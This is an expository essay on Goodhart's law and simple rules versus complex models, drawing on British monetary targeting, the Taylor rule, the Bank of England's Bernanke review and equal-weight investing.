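# Goodhart's law and the choice between simple rules and complex models in running organisations

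## Rules, models and proxy measures

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone uses it to control what happens. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975, in a paper about managing the money supply, and social scientists have since applied it to schools, hospitals, police forces and companies. It matters to organisations because they can rarely observe directly what they want. A hospital exists to get patients well and a bank has to survive the next crisis, but their managers see waiting times and capital ratios, and act on those.

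Managers also have to choose how to turn such numbers into decisions. They can follow a few simple rules and change them often, or build an elaborate model of the business and act on its results. Both approaches rely on past patterns continuing. Those patterns can fail because outside conditions have changed, or because customers, staff or competitors have changed their behaviour in response to the rule itself.

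### Simple rules and complex models

A simple rule is a decision procedure that uses few inputs and few or no numbers estimated from data, and that a person can state and apply from memory. For example, the owner of a hardware shop might order fifty boxes of screws whenever fewer than twenty remain on the shelf. A complex model represents the business or its surroundings with many quantities estimated from data, and someone uses it to calculate a decision. For example, a supermarket chain's software might estimate how price, weather, weekday and school holidays affect the sales of every product in every store, and then work out that night's orders.

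The shopkeeper and the chain must both decide how much to order, but they differ in how many numbers they must first estimate from past sales. The shopkeeper's twenty and fifty probably began as guesses, which he corrected after running out of screws once or twice. The chain's software may hold thousands of estimates, each with some estimation error, the gap between a quantity estimated from limited data and its true value.

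A rule can leave out a lot of information and still work. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009), a review of research on simple decision procedures, describes how a baseball fielder catches a high ball. The player watches the ball, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He reaches the right spot without estimating distance, wind or spin. The method works only if the ball is already high in the air. Business rules also work well in some conditions and badly in others, so someone has to find out which conditions suit each rule.

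How much a firm can gain by estimating things also depends on whether it faces risk or uncertainty, a distinction the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Under risk, a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each, either by calculation or from a long record of similar cases. Under uncertainty, nobody knows those probabilities. Knight's business example of risk, which *The Limits of Numerical Probability* quotes, is the bursting of champagne bottles. A producer who fills many thousands of bottles can't say which will burst, but can predict the share that will and enter the loss in the accounts as an ordinary cost. A company launching a product unlike anything on the market has no comparable record of past cases.

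Knight thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty explained why profit exists. If every hazard could be measured, competitors would all include it in their prices, and nothing would remain beyond costs. Many later decision theorists have objected that a person can always put a subjective probability on an event, as one does when accepting a bet, which turns uncertainty back into risk. People can do this, but a probability based on judgement has no record behind it, and a model that uses it will be only as good as the judgement.

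### Why a model with more fitted numbers can predict worse

It seems obvious that a method which uses more information should predict better, cost aside. The statistics of prediction show why it need not. Suppose a shop forecasts next week's sales, and measures each miss by squaring the gap between the forecast and the sales that follow. Averaged over many forecasts, this expected squared error splits into three parts:

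expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that comes from a method's built-in assumptions. If a forecaster could collect many fresh samples of past data and make a forecast from each, the bias would be the gap between the average forecast and the truth. Variance is how much those forecasts would scatter around their average, so it measures how sensitive the method is to the particular data it uses. Noise is the part of sales that no method could foresee. It is the same for every method, so a comparison can leave it out.

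If a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, its expected squared error, leaving out unpredictable noise, is 3² + 1 = 10. A complex model with a bias of 1 and a variance of 16 has an error of 1² + 16 = 17, so it forecasts worse. Its forecasts would be closer to the truth if averaged over many sales histories, but the shop has only one history and therefore one set of estimates, which may be far off.

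More data changes the ranking. With most standard methods of estimation, variance shrinks in proportion to the amount of data, while bias stays the same. With four times the data, the simple rule scores 9 + 0.25 = 9.25 and the complex model 1 + 4 = 5. The scores are equal at a little under twice the original data. The better choice therefore depends on the amount of data, even for a single shop with a single forecasting problem.

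Gigerenzer and Brighton use temperature data to show that a model that fits past data more closely can give worse predictions. They drew samples of 30 observations from London's daily mean temperatures in 2000 and fitted polynomial curves to them. A polynomial of higher degree can bend more often and has more fitted numbers (four for degree 3, thirteen for degree 12). As the degree rose, the curves matched the 30 points more closely, but their error on days outside the sample fell and then rose again. A curve of degree 4 predicted best. They repeated the exercise for an invented town whose true temperature curve had degree 3. There a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, although only the degree-10 curve could match the true curve given enough data.

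Simple rules can also predict better than complex models on ordinary social data. Multiple regression, the standard technique, estimates how much weight each predictor deserves. Tallying counts the predictors that favour each option and weights them all equally. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of the two on 20 data sets, with tasks such as guessing which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the original data more closely, but tallying was more accurate on average on new data. Earlier work had found that equal weights do well when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are ten or fewer cases per predictor, and when the predictors overlap, all conditions common in business problems.

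Gigerenzer and Brighton advocate simple rules, so their counterexamples are useful. Their favourite rule chooses between two options using the first predictor that separates them and ignores the rest. In one artificial environment this rule had no bias but still did worse than a more laborious version of itself, because the laborious version had lower variance.

These calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. When conditions change, older data become a poor guide, so there is less useful data. Suppose the shop with four times the data had four years of records, and a discount rival opened across the road a year ago. Only the last year describes the shop's current market. Using that year alone raises the complex model's error from 5 back to 17 and the simple rule's from 9.25 to 10. Using all four years would keep the variance down but increase the bias, because the estimates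 would partly describe the market before the rival opened.

The change can hurt the simple rule too. Its assumptions suited the old market, and if the rival's arrival raises the rule's bias from 3 to 5, it scores 26, worse than the complex model. But the simple rule is quicker to revise, which is an advantage only if someone does revise it. Revision means a deliberate change to a rule, model, measure or target in response to results. A shopkeeper can revise two numbers in an afternoon, but re-estimating thousands takes data from the new conditions, which may not exist for another year.

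### Goals, proxies and three versions of the law

The changes in conditions discussed so far came from outside the organisation, but Goodhart's law concerns changes that an organisation causes by acting on a measure.

A goal is what the organisation wants. Often nobody can measure it, so managers use a measurable quantity, called a proxy measure, in its place. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of a software company, where counting the lines of code a programmer writes is much easier than judging how well the code performs. A target is a value of a measure that managers tell people to reach, with consequences if they do not. Gaming is raising a measure by means that do not serve the goal, such as writing ten lines of code where two would do. Manheim adds that the goal itself may be muddled before anyone chooses a measure. A committee whose members want different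 things can agree on a measure without agreeing on what it stands for.

Goodhart stated his law at a central-banking conference in Sydney: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He was responding to the failure of relationships between money and incomes that several central banks had just begun to rely on in setting policy. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a change in policy alters the behaviour from which economists estimated its effects. Goodhart regards his own law as somewhat broader, because the authorities who set a target may also change their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation, so that they can announce a success.

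According to *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999), the law concerns real relationships, not spurious correlations, but these relationships depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a third version, by the American social scientist Donald Campbell, whom Manheim credits with noticing the problem first. Campbell wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more it will tend to distort the processes it is meant to monitor.

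People often treat Goodhart's, Strathern's and Campbell's claims as one law, but they differ. Suppose a call centre's records show that teams with short calls have satisfied customers, because skilled staff solve problems fast. The manager then orders everyone to keep calls under four minutes. Goodhart's claim is that the link between short calls and satisfied customers will tend to weaken. This may happen without any dishonesty, since hurrying novices does not make them experts. Strathern's claim, which omits Goodhart's "tend to", is that call length no longer shows the manager which teams are good. Only Campbell's claim also covers harm to the work being measured. Staff who hang up on difficult callers at three minutes fifty make the statistic unreliable and the service worse than it was before anybody measured it.

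Campbell also treats the problem as a matter of degree. The more people use an indicator, the stronger the pressure to distort it, so one that someone only glances at once a year may stay fairly reliable. Strathern's sentence unfortunately makes no such distinction, and managers who took it literally would have to give up targets altogether.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

None of the three wordings gives a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

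Regressional failure needs nothing more than an imperfect measure and somebody who picks the highest scores. Take a bank that ranks its branches by a customer survey. Suppose the true quality of service varies between branches with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of 3 points, and the survey adds an error, unrelated to quality, with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then

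expected true gap = 3² / (3² + 4²) × measured gap = 9/25 × measured gap

A branch that scores 10 points above average is therefore, on the best estimate, 3.6 points above it, and the other 6.4 points are luck. If head office expects another 10 next year, it will be disappointed and may wrongly conclude that the branch has grown complacent, even though nobody has cheated and nothing has changed. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure. A better survey reduces the effect. With an error of 1 point instead of 4, the fraction rises to 9/10.

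Extremal failure occurs when choosing options by a measure leads to values outside the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Suppose a chain of cafés finds that its sites with more passers-by sell more coffee, based on high streets with one to five thousand people a day. It then takes the busiest site on offer, a railway concourse with sixty thousand people a day, most of them hurrying to catch a train. If sales fall short, the relationship may have flattened gradually, too slightly to show up between one and five thousand, or the concourse may work differently from a street. Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as separate cases, an insufficient model and a change of regime. The distinction matters in practice because a better curve fitted to the high-street data might help with gradual flattening but could not help if the concourse works differently.

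Causal failure comes from the organisation's own intervention. A software company notices that customers who log in often tend to renew their subscriptions, so it redesigns the program to log in automatically whenever the computer starts. Logins rise sharply but renewals don't change, because satisfaction with the product had been causing both. This kind of failure could happen even to a company that understands the relationship perfectly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, building enough windmills in a windy area alters the wind, so the earlier measurements no longer describe the place.

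In adversarial failure, other people pursuing their own goals do the damage. Sometimes they act without any incentive from the organisation. Suppliers who know that a buyer ranks bids by headline price will quote low and recover the money through charges for delivery and spare parts. In other cases the organisation creates the incentive. A bank that pays its staff for each new account may find one customer's savings spread over five accounts. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second pattern the cobra effect, after a story they treat as possibly legend, in which the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

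The right remedy depends on which mechanism is at fault. The bank need only shrink its survey score towards the average before acting on it. The café chain should distrust predictions about conditions it has not experienced, and the software company could have tried its automatic login on a few hundred customers first. When people are gaming the measure, Manheim suggests keeping it secret, choosing among several measures at random, spreading the weight over many of them, or deciding after the fact which to use. He also recommends that designers try to game a measure themselves before they introduce it. But staff who cannot find out how their employer judges them have little reason to think the judgement fair, and they cannot easily learn from it.

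### How much damage to expect

Even when the mechanism is known, it is unclear how bad things will get if an organisation keeps pushing a measure upwards. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) work this out mathematically for some cases in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They then examine how G behaves when M exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit.

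There is no Goodhart effect if the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. In the benign form, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among the selected cases, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak form, the goal levels off short of its maximum. In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises.

Which of these occurs depends partly on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how often extreme values turn up. A light-tailed quantity, such as human height, almost never strays far from its average. A heavy-tailed one, such as the size of insurance losses, now and then takes an enormous value. When goal and discrepancy both follow normal distributions, which are light-tailed, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the result is benign. For a high threshold m, the expected value of the goal is close to

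m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b that of the discrepancy, and c their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. Give the goal a standard deviation of 4 and the discrepancy one of 3. If they are unrelated, the goal comes to 64 per cent of the threshold. With a correlation of 0.5 between them it comes to 59 per cent, and with a correlation of −0.5 to 77 per cent. The negative case does better because the measure then marks good performers down, and a branch that scores highly in spite of this must be very good. In all three cases a higher threshold brings a higher goal. The fading correlation means only that the order within the top group becomes uninformative. Head office can safely recruit from its best-scoring branches, and should not read much into which of them came first.

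Heavy tails in the discrepancy are more dangerous. If the goal is light-tailed, an extremely high score is then far more likely to reflect a huge error than a huge achievement. When the error is unrelated to the goal, the result is the weak form, which gets worse as the tail gets heavier. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest discrepancies go with the smallest values of the goal, as might happen in a sales force where the people who sell least inflate their figures most. This produces the strong form, and the expected goal falls in proportion to 1/m^(b − 1), where m is the threshold and b is now larger for lighter tails. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter when b is 3 and to an eighth when b is 4. A lighter tail therefore does more harm in this case, the reverse of the result for unrelated errors.

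That is one constructed example, and the model includes no one who studies the measure and adapts to it. But it shows that two proxies can look equally good in ordinary use and behave quite differently under optimisation pressure, depending on rare cases that an organisation may have seen only a few times. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave to future work the question of how common heavy tails are among the measures people use.

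## British money supply targets and the interest-rate rules that followed

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he made his remark in Sydney. He had recently watched the breakdown of a relationship that linked the amount of money people and companies in Britain held to their incomes, to prices and to interest rates. If this relationship is steady, a central bank can work out which interest rate will produce a given stock of money, and can judge from the stock of money how fast spending and prices are likely to rise.

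### An equation for money and the reform that broke it

British economists could not estimate the link properly until the late 1960s, because comprehensive monetary statistics began only after an official inquiry in 1959. In *Setting monetary objectives*, Fforde (1982), who had been a director of the Bank, described how enthusiastic people there were about the first results. Officials hoped to turn monetary policy from an art into a science.

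They followed two measures of money. M1 is cash plus the bank deposits that customers can draw on at once. M3 adds deposits held for a term, including very large ones on which banks pay market rates of interest. The Bank's equations assumed that people have a desired holding of money and move towards it gradually. With every quantity in logarithms,

desired money = a₀ + a₁ × real income + a₂ × prices + a₃ × interest rate

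change in money = (1 − γ) × (desired money − last quarter's money)

In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), Hacche estimated the demand for M3 using data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971. The estimate of γ was 0.641, so people closed about 36 per cent of the gap between their actual and desired money holdings each quarter, and over 80 per cent within a year. A 1 per cent rise in real income raised M3 by 0.162 per cent in the same quarter and by 0.162 ÷ 0.359 = 0.45 per cent in the long run.

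Eight years of data gave these numbers weak support. The estimated effect of income on M3 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Hacche fitted the equations to quarterly changes in money. Equations fitted to the level of money matched past data more closely, and one accounted for 98 per cent of the variation, but they forecast the following years worse, often much worse.

Until 1971 the authorities set ceilings on bank lending, and the big banks ran a cartel that paid depositors 2 percentage points less than the Bank's own rate. That September, a reform called Competition and Credit Control abolished both. From then on the Bank meant to control credit mainly through interest rates. Fforde explains that the equations had helped make this approach attractive, because they seemed to show that M3 responded to changes in interest rates that the economy could tolerate.

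Hacche checked the old equations against the ten quarters that followed. The M3 equation forecast too little growth in nine of them and missed by more than twice its standard error in eight. The M1 equation missed by that much in only two. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20 per cent and M3 by about 75 per cent.

Once the cartel had gone, banks competed for large deposits, and the gap between the rates they charged and the rates they paid narrowed. Sometimes it turned negative, so a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. The loan added to measured lending and the deposit to measured money, though the company had spent nothing. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, points out that the old data could not have revealed this danger. The cartel had kept the gap constant, so the equations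 contained no estimate of what would happen if it changed, and more refined statistical methods could not have produced one from the same data.

One of the reform's tools, the Bank's power to order banks to place "special deposits" with it, made matters worse. The orders were meant to leave banks short of funds, but banks responded by bidding harder for deposits. This further narrowed the gap between loan and deposit rates and made it more profitable to borrow money and redeposit it.

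Goodhart had foreseen part of this. In February 1971 he advised colleagues to focus on M1, because money moving between deposits and other assets after the reform would make M3 misleading. The paper sent to the Treasury included a weaker version of this advice, along with the argument that since imposing ceilings had not visibly affected M3, removing them should not either. Goodhart thinks this might have been true if the cartel had not ended at the same time.

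The equation was hard to repair, even for people who knew what had gone wrong. When Hacche added five quarters of post-reform data, the old form of the equation gave a γ slightly above one, which would mean that money never settles at any level. Adding the interest rate on large deposits produced more plausible numbers, but he had to make assumptions about that rate's influence before 1971. He tried four versions and chose among them partly by how well they forecast the same quarters that were supposed to test the equation. He warned that the results might be an unreliable guide to the future.

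The government would not accept higher interest rates. By Goodhart's account, M3 was growing at almost 30 per cent a year in mid-1973. At the end of that year the Bank reintroduced direct control through a scheme that Goodhart had designed and a colleague nicknamed the corset. It penalised banks for attracting extra interest-bearing deposits.

### The Lucas critique

Goodhart's law grew out of this experience, before anyone in Britain had published a money target. Strathern's later wording, in which a measure becomes a target, therefore fits the original case rather badly. The Bank had relied on a regularity to justify a new method of control, which then changed the conditions that had produced the regularity.

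Robert Lucas made a more systematic argument in 1976. Economists were then using large models, fitted to past data, to compare untried policies. Lucas objected that people act on their expectations, and a new policy gives them reason to change those expectations.

Suppose that inflation in some country tends to stay where it is, so workers expect next year's inflation to equal this year's, and ask for that plus 1 per cent. An economist fits an equation to the records and finds

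wage rise = 1 + last year's inflation

The central bank then convinces everybody that it will return inflation to 2 per cent within a year, whatever happens. After a year of 6 per cent inflation, the equation predicts wage rises of 7 per cent, but workers who believe the bank ask for 3 per cent. The equation fitted the old data perfectly, but it would have misled anyone who used it to judge the new policy.

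Lucas's argument concerns expectations, while much of the British trouble came from bankers and company treasurers doing profitable things that the cartel had prevented. Lucas's and Goodhart's arguments are both reasons not to assume that an estimate made under one set of rules will hold under another. Lucas's remedy was more ambitious than anything Goodhart had suggested. He proposed that economists model things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and work out from them how behaviour would change. That advice led to elaborate models of the kind that central banks, including the Bank of England, later used for forecasting.

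### Published money targets, 1976 to 1987

Britain began to publish money targets in 1976, five years after the estimated link had failed. The pound was falling, and the Chancellor, Denis Healey, wanted to reassure the markets. In July he said that M3 should grow by about 12 per cent over the financial year. According to *The long road to 1981*, a history of the targets, this was closer to a forecast than a commitment, but the markets began to treat it as a target. In December, while negotiating a loan from the International Monetary Fund, he gave a range of 9 to 13 per cent for £M3, which leaves out deposits in foreign currencies. Later ranges came down to 7 to 11 per cent by 1979 (Hansard, 1979).

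No equation stood behind these numbers. Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, drew on his time as a junior economist at the Bank. An internal note of 1977 had concluded that there was no obvious simple equation for M3. The most reliable one in the building related banknotes to consumer spending, and the Bank used it to plan work at its printing plant. Officials instead tracked £M3 through an accounting identity:

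growth in £M3 = government borrowing − government debt sold outside the banks + bank lending + flows from abroad

This accounting identity always adds up, so it can't fail as the estimated equations had, but it does not show what causes what. Hotson argues the real purpose was to restrain government spending. Anyone who wanted to borrow more now had to explain how that would affect the published figure.

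The target was also incomplete as a rule, because there was no procedure for deciding how far the Bank should raise interest rates if £M3 grew too fast. It did constrain policy at times. In 1977 the authorities were buying foreign currency to hold the pound down and protect exporters. This increased the money supply, so Healey stopped the intervention to keep to his target.

Goodhart himself supported targets of this kind. Politicians nearly always found a reason to put off raising interest rates, and he thought an annual target would help counteract that, though he did not want a rule fixed for the long run. Hotson describes him as the only senior official who consistently challenged the preference for discretion.

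Margaret Thatcher's government committed much more strongly to money supply targets. Its Medium-Term Financial Strategy, published in March 1980, set ranges for £M3 growth that fell each year, from 7 to 11 per cent in 1980–81 to 4 to 8 per cent in 1983–84. *The long road to 1981* puts growth over the first target period at 19.1 per cent.

Part of the overshoot came from the corset. Banks and their customers had learned to arrange loans outside the controlled balance sheets, which became easy to do through foreign centres after Britain abolished exchange controls in 1979. When the government scrapped the corset in June 1980, business returned to the banks and M3 jumped. The earlier figures had therefore been too low, and the later ones exaggerated how fast credit was growing.

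M3 also grew because people saved more in the deep recession and struggling companies borrowed from banks. Meanwhile, the pound had risen steeply and unemployment was climbing fast. Following the target would have meant keeping interest rates at 17 per cent or raising them. Instead, the Bank cut them in three steps to 12 per cent between July 1980 and March 1981, with M3 still above its range. Fforde defends the decision, arguing that other evidence, including the exchange rate, showed policy to be as tight as anyone had intended.

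The government had chosen to target £M3, the measure with the worse record. *The 1981 Budget*, a historical study, notes that the relationship between M1 and national income had held through the 1970s, while the one between £M3 and inflation had not. Fforde explains the choice of broad money partly by its accounting link to government borrowing. He adds that targeting M1 would have left interest rates as the only means of control, that nobody could estimate their effects closely enough, and that financial innovation could disturb M1 too.

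Ministers revised the strategy repeatedly. In 1982 they set a single, higher target range for three measures of money. The Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1985) records that the Chancellor had in effect suspended the £M3 target in autumn 1985. The next Budget replaced the range of 5 to 9 per cent with one of 11 to 15. Hansard (1987) gives actual growth as 19 per cent and confirms that the government then set no target for broad money.

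In October 1986 the Bank's Governor reviewed the experience in a lecture, printed as *Financial change and broad money*. £M3 growth had met only two of its last six annual targets, one of them after ministers had raised the range. The velocity of broad money (the ratio of national income to the stock of money) had mostly risen from the war until 1979, but had fallen by 4 per cent a year since 1980. Banks had entered the mortgage market and were paying interest on far more of their deposits, so people were willing to hold more money for a given income. Much of this would have happened without any target. The 1980s overshoots are therefore a less pure example of Goodhart's law than the 1971 failure, although evasion of the corset certainly distorted the measure.

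The target failed, but inflation fell from a peak of over 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. The Governor warned that cheap imported commodities accounted for some of the recent fall. Fforde argues that the targets were still vital at the start, because they let the government signal a break with the past without publishing a goal for unemployment. He had helped to run the policy, and nobody can know what the government would have achieved with a different signal.

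The Governor also objected to revising simple rules often. A rule that everyone understands disciplines the authorities and shows markets what to expect. If the authorities keep adjusting or overriding it, even for good reasons, people may see each change as a loss of nerve. A shopkeeper can change his reorder point freely because his customers don't care what it is. But a central bank that uses its rule to shape expectations risks its credibility with every revision, so it may do better to choose a rule it will rarely need to change.

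### Does the law condemn all targets?

In *goodhart as epistemologist*, the economist Dan Davies argues that the popular version of the law has lost its meaning. He says Goodhart was warning against steering by an intermediate quantity that someone believes to be related to the goal, not against targets in general. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, which remains a good measure. Managers should therefore target the thing they care about, even if something else is easier to measure.

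Davies says the target was M0, the narrowest measure, which consists of cash and banks' balances at the Bank of England. The Bank's documents from the time show that it was M3. M0 became a target later. Hansard's *Monetary policy*, the record of the 1986 Budget speech, gives it a target range of 3 to 7 per cent for the previous year, alongside the range for £M3. The Bank had earlier considered controlling the monetary base, which is close to M0, and decided against it. The error does not weaken the argument, since M3 was just as much an intermediate quantity. Goodhart's support for annual targets is also consistent with the argument.

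After a failed attempt to fix the exchange rate, the British government began to target inflation itself in the early 1990s, and in 1997 it gave the Bank control of interest rates. Monetary Frameworks, a classification of countries' monetary policies, judges that the Bank mostly met its targets from 1997 to 2023, with overshoots in 2011 and from late 2021 to 2023. When inflation passed 11 per cent in 2022, nobody needed to redefine it or explain that the figure was misleading. Inflation has stayed more informative under pressure than £M3 did, which supports Davies.

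But the advice is hard to follow, because a change in interest rates takes a year or two to have most of its effect on inflation. A central bank that waits for inflation to move will react too late. It has to act on a forecast, which is itself an intermediate quantity built from estimated relationships.

Goodhart's original sentence also still holds in a way that Davies does not mention. In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler burns the most fuel on the coldest days and the room stays at 20 degrees. The records will show no relationship between fuel and room temperature, although the boiler heats the room. If a central bank controls inflation well, the statistical links between interest rates and inflation will fade from the data in the same way, and the bank will find it harder to estimate the effects of its policy.

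### The Taylor rule

In 1993 the American economist John Taylor proposed a rule that leaves the money supply out altogether. It sets the interest rate directly:

interest rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

The neutral real rate is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. The output gap is the percentage by which national output exceeds what the economy can sustain without pushing inflation up, so it is negative in a slump. If the neutral real rate is 2 per cent, inflation 4, the target 2 and the output gap −1, then

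2 + 4 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) + 0.5 × (−1) = 6.5 per cent

Inflation enters Taylor's rule twice, so an extra point of inflation raises the interest rate by a point and a half. Borrowing then costs more even after allowing for inflation, which slows spending. Taylor chose round numbers for the weights and showed that the result came close to what the US Federal Reserve had done from 1987 to 1992. Unlike the British money targets, his rule specifies a response to every reading, and a fall in velocity does not affect it.

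The rule's close match with six good years does not show that it would work in others. A central bank can't test a rule by experiment, but it can try rules out in models of the economy. A complicated rule can always do at least as well as a simple one inside the model it was derived from, but economists disagree about which model is right.

In *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (1999), Andrew Levin, Volker Wieland and John Williams took four models of the American economy and looked in each for the interest-rate rules that kept output and inflation steadiest without large swings in interest rates. They then tested the best rules from one model in the other three.

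Complicated rules responded to more variables and to more of their past values. In the model they were designed for, they did barely better than a good simple rule based on the current output gap, average inflation over the past year and the previous interest rate. In other models they could do badly, because their extra weights were tuned to peculiarities of a single model. The simple rules stayed close to the best achievable result in all four models. This resembles the problem of a curve that fits 30 temperatures too closely, except that the rule is fitted to the details of one theory rather than to the accidents of a sample.

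Rules that adjusted last quarter's interest rate up or down did much better than rules that, like Taylor's, worked out the level afresh each time. All four models also assumed that people anticipate policy, which makes gradual changes powerful because everyone expects more to follow. In models where people only look back, a rule that relies heavily on the previous interest rate can make the economy unstable. In their 2010 survey, *Simple and Robust Rules for Monetary Policy*, Taylor and Williams concluded from a wider range of studies that simple rules are generally more robust than policies optimised for one model, though they also discussed this exception. "Robust" here means that a rule performs well across the models researchers have tried, which may not include every relevant one.

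Athanasios Orphanides, an economist who worked at the Federal Reserve, raised a more practical difficulty, which is that nobody can observe the output gap. Statisticians revise the figures for output for years, and estimates of what the economy could sustain change even more. His *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001) found that the interest rates Taylor's rule gives on revised data differ considerably from those it would have given on the figures available when officials had to decide.

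In the example above, suppose officials believed the output gap was −5 when it was really −1. The rule would give 4.5 per cent instead of 6.5, and policy would be far too loose. Orphanides later argued that American officials made roughly this mistake in the 1970s, when they overestimated how much the economy could produce. If he is right, a Taylor rule using the figures available at the time would not have prevented the inflation. The neutral real rate cannot be observed either. A rule that only adjusts the previous interest rate does not need it, which is another advantage of the rules that did best in the four models, but such a rule may still need the output gap. The Taylor rule is therefore simple to apply, but it depends on two numbers that may come from a complex model.

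### The Bernanke review

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee votes on interest rates after studying a forecast, rather than following a Taylor rule. In 2021 and 2022 the forecasts badly underestimated inflation. In July 2023 the Bank announced that Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, would review how it made and used its forecasts. The Bank of England (2024) published his report on 12 April 2024 and promised to act on all 12 recommendations.

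Bernanke found serious shortcomings in COMPASS, the Bank's central model, which belongs to the family that grew out of Lucas's advice. The Bank also ran its forecasts on outdated software. Staff spent time on manual work and on adjusting results by judgement, which left less time to examine why earlier forecasts had been wrong. He did not think the Bank had done unusually badly, and Scottish Financial News' *Ben Bernanke’s review sparks major changes in Bank of England’s operations* quotes him as saying that its difficulties "were hardly unique", though they had served as a stress test.

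He also wanted the Bank to put less weight on its central forecast and to drop the fan chart, which surrounds the forecast with shaded bands for more and less likely outcomes. He recommended using more scenarios instead, to work through what would happen if, say, wages responded more strongly to a jump in energy prices. A scenario can be useful even when nobody knows how likely it is, whereas a fan chart attaches probabilities to the future and so treats it as a matter of risk, in Knight's sense.

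The Bank's first response was cautious. According to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*, it announced a phased programme of upgrades and said it would reconsider the role of the central forecast, but that using scenarios needed careful thought. Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarised the reactions of economists who follow the Bank closely. Some of the discussion was about questions the review had left open, such as whether the committee should publish its preferred path for interest rates and whether staff should own the forecast.

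By 2026 the Bank of England had changed the structure of its quarterly report. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for July explains that the new structure better reflects the range of evidence behind decisions. Bernanke had recommended making staff responsible for pointing out significant forecast errors and tracing their sources, and the Bank's most direct response was its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), published in January. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the new methods.

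Bernanke was most interested in the errors that remain after allowing for surprises in the forecast's standard assumptions. If gas prices double a month after the Bank publishes a forecast that assumed they would stay flat, the forecast will be wrong, but there may be nothing to fix. If the forecast is still wrong after staff put the true gas prices into the model, the error probably comes from the model or the judgements staff added.

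## Equal shares against an optimised investment portfolio

Investment allows a cleaner test of simple rules against complex models than central banking does. When a central bank's forecast fails, it is hard to tell how much of the error came from poor estimates and how much from people reacting to policy. An ordinary investor has almost no effect on share prices, and nobody moves a share price to influence how she divides her savings, so if a complex method does worse than a simple one, gaming is not the reason.

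The complex method is mean-variance optimisation, which the American economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. The investor lists the assets she could buy and looks at their past returns. She estimates the average return of each asset and its variance, which measures how widely the returns swing around that average. For each pair of assets she also estimates the covariance. From these numbers she can calculate the expected return and variance of any mixture. She then chooses the weights (the fraction of her money in each asset) that give the highest value of

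expected return − (γ ÷ 2) × variance

where γ is larger the more she dislikes risk. A month later she adds the newest returns, drops the oldest, estimates everything again and trades to the new weights.

The simple rule, 1/N, is to put an equal share into each of N assets and trade back to equal shares at regular intervals. It needs no estimates. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an early draft of the best-known study of the rule, quotes a version from about the fourth century, in which Rabbi Issac bar Aha advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand.

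### How small errors move the weights

With N assets, the optimiser needs estimates of N average returns and N(N + 1)/2 variances and covariances. That makes 25 + 325 = 350 estimates for 25 assets and 50 + 1,275 = 1,325 for 50. Researchers often use ten years of monthly returns, which gives 6,000 observations for 50 assets, or about 4.5 per estimate.

Average returns are the hardest to estimate. If a share's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, its average over ten years will typically miss the true average by 20/√10 = 6.3 points, and the true average may be only 8%. Getting the typical error down to 1 point would take 400 years of data. Daily prices wouldn't help much, because an average return depends mainly on the first and last prices.

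DeMiguel and colleagues show what such errors do with two assets that are really equivalent. Both return 8 per cent a year on average with a standard deviation of 20, and their correlation is 0.99, so they move almost in step. The right answer is half the money in each. Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent. When two assets are equally volatile, and the returns are measured above the safe interest rate, the optimal weight on the first is

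(first return − correlation × second return) ÷ ((1 − correlation) × (first return + second return))

= (9 − 0.99 × 8) ÷ (0.01 × 17) = 6.35

She should therefore put 635 per cent of her money into the first asset and −535 per cent into the second. The negative share is a short sale, which means she borrows the second asset and sells it to buy more of the first. Her true average return would still be 8 per cent, but its standard deviation would rise from 20 to 26 per cent.

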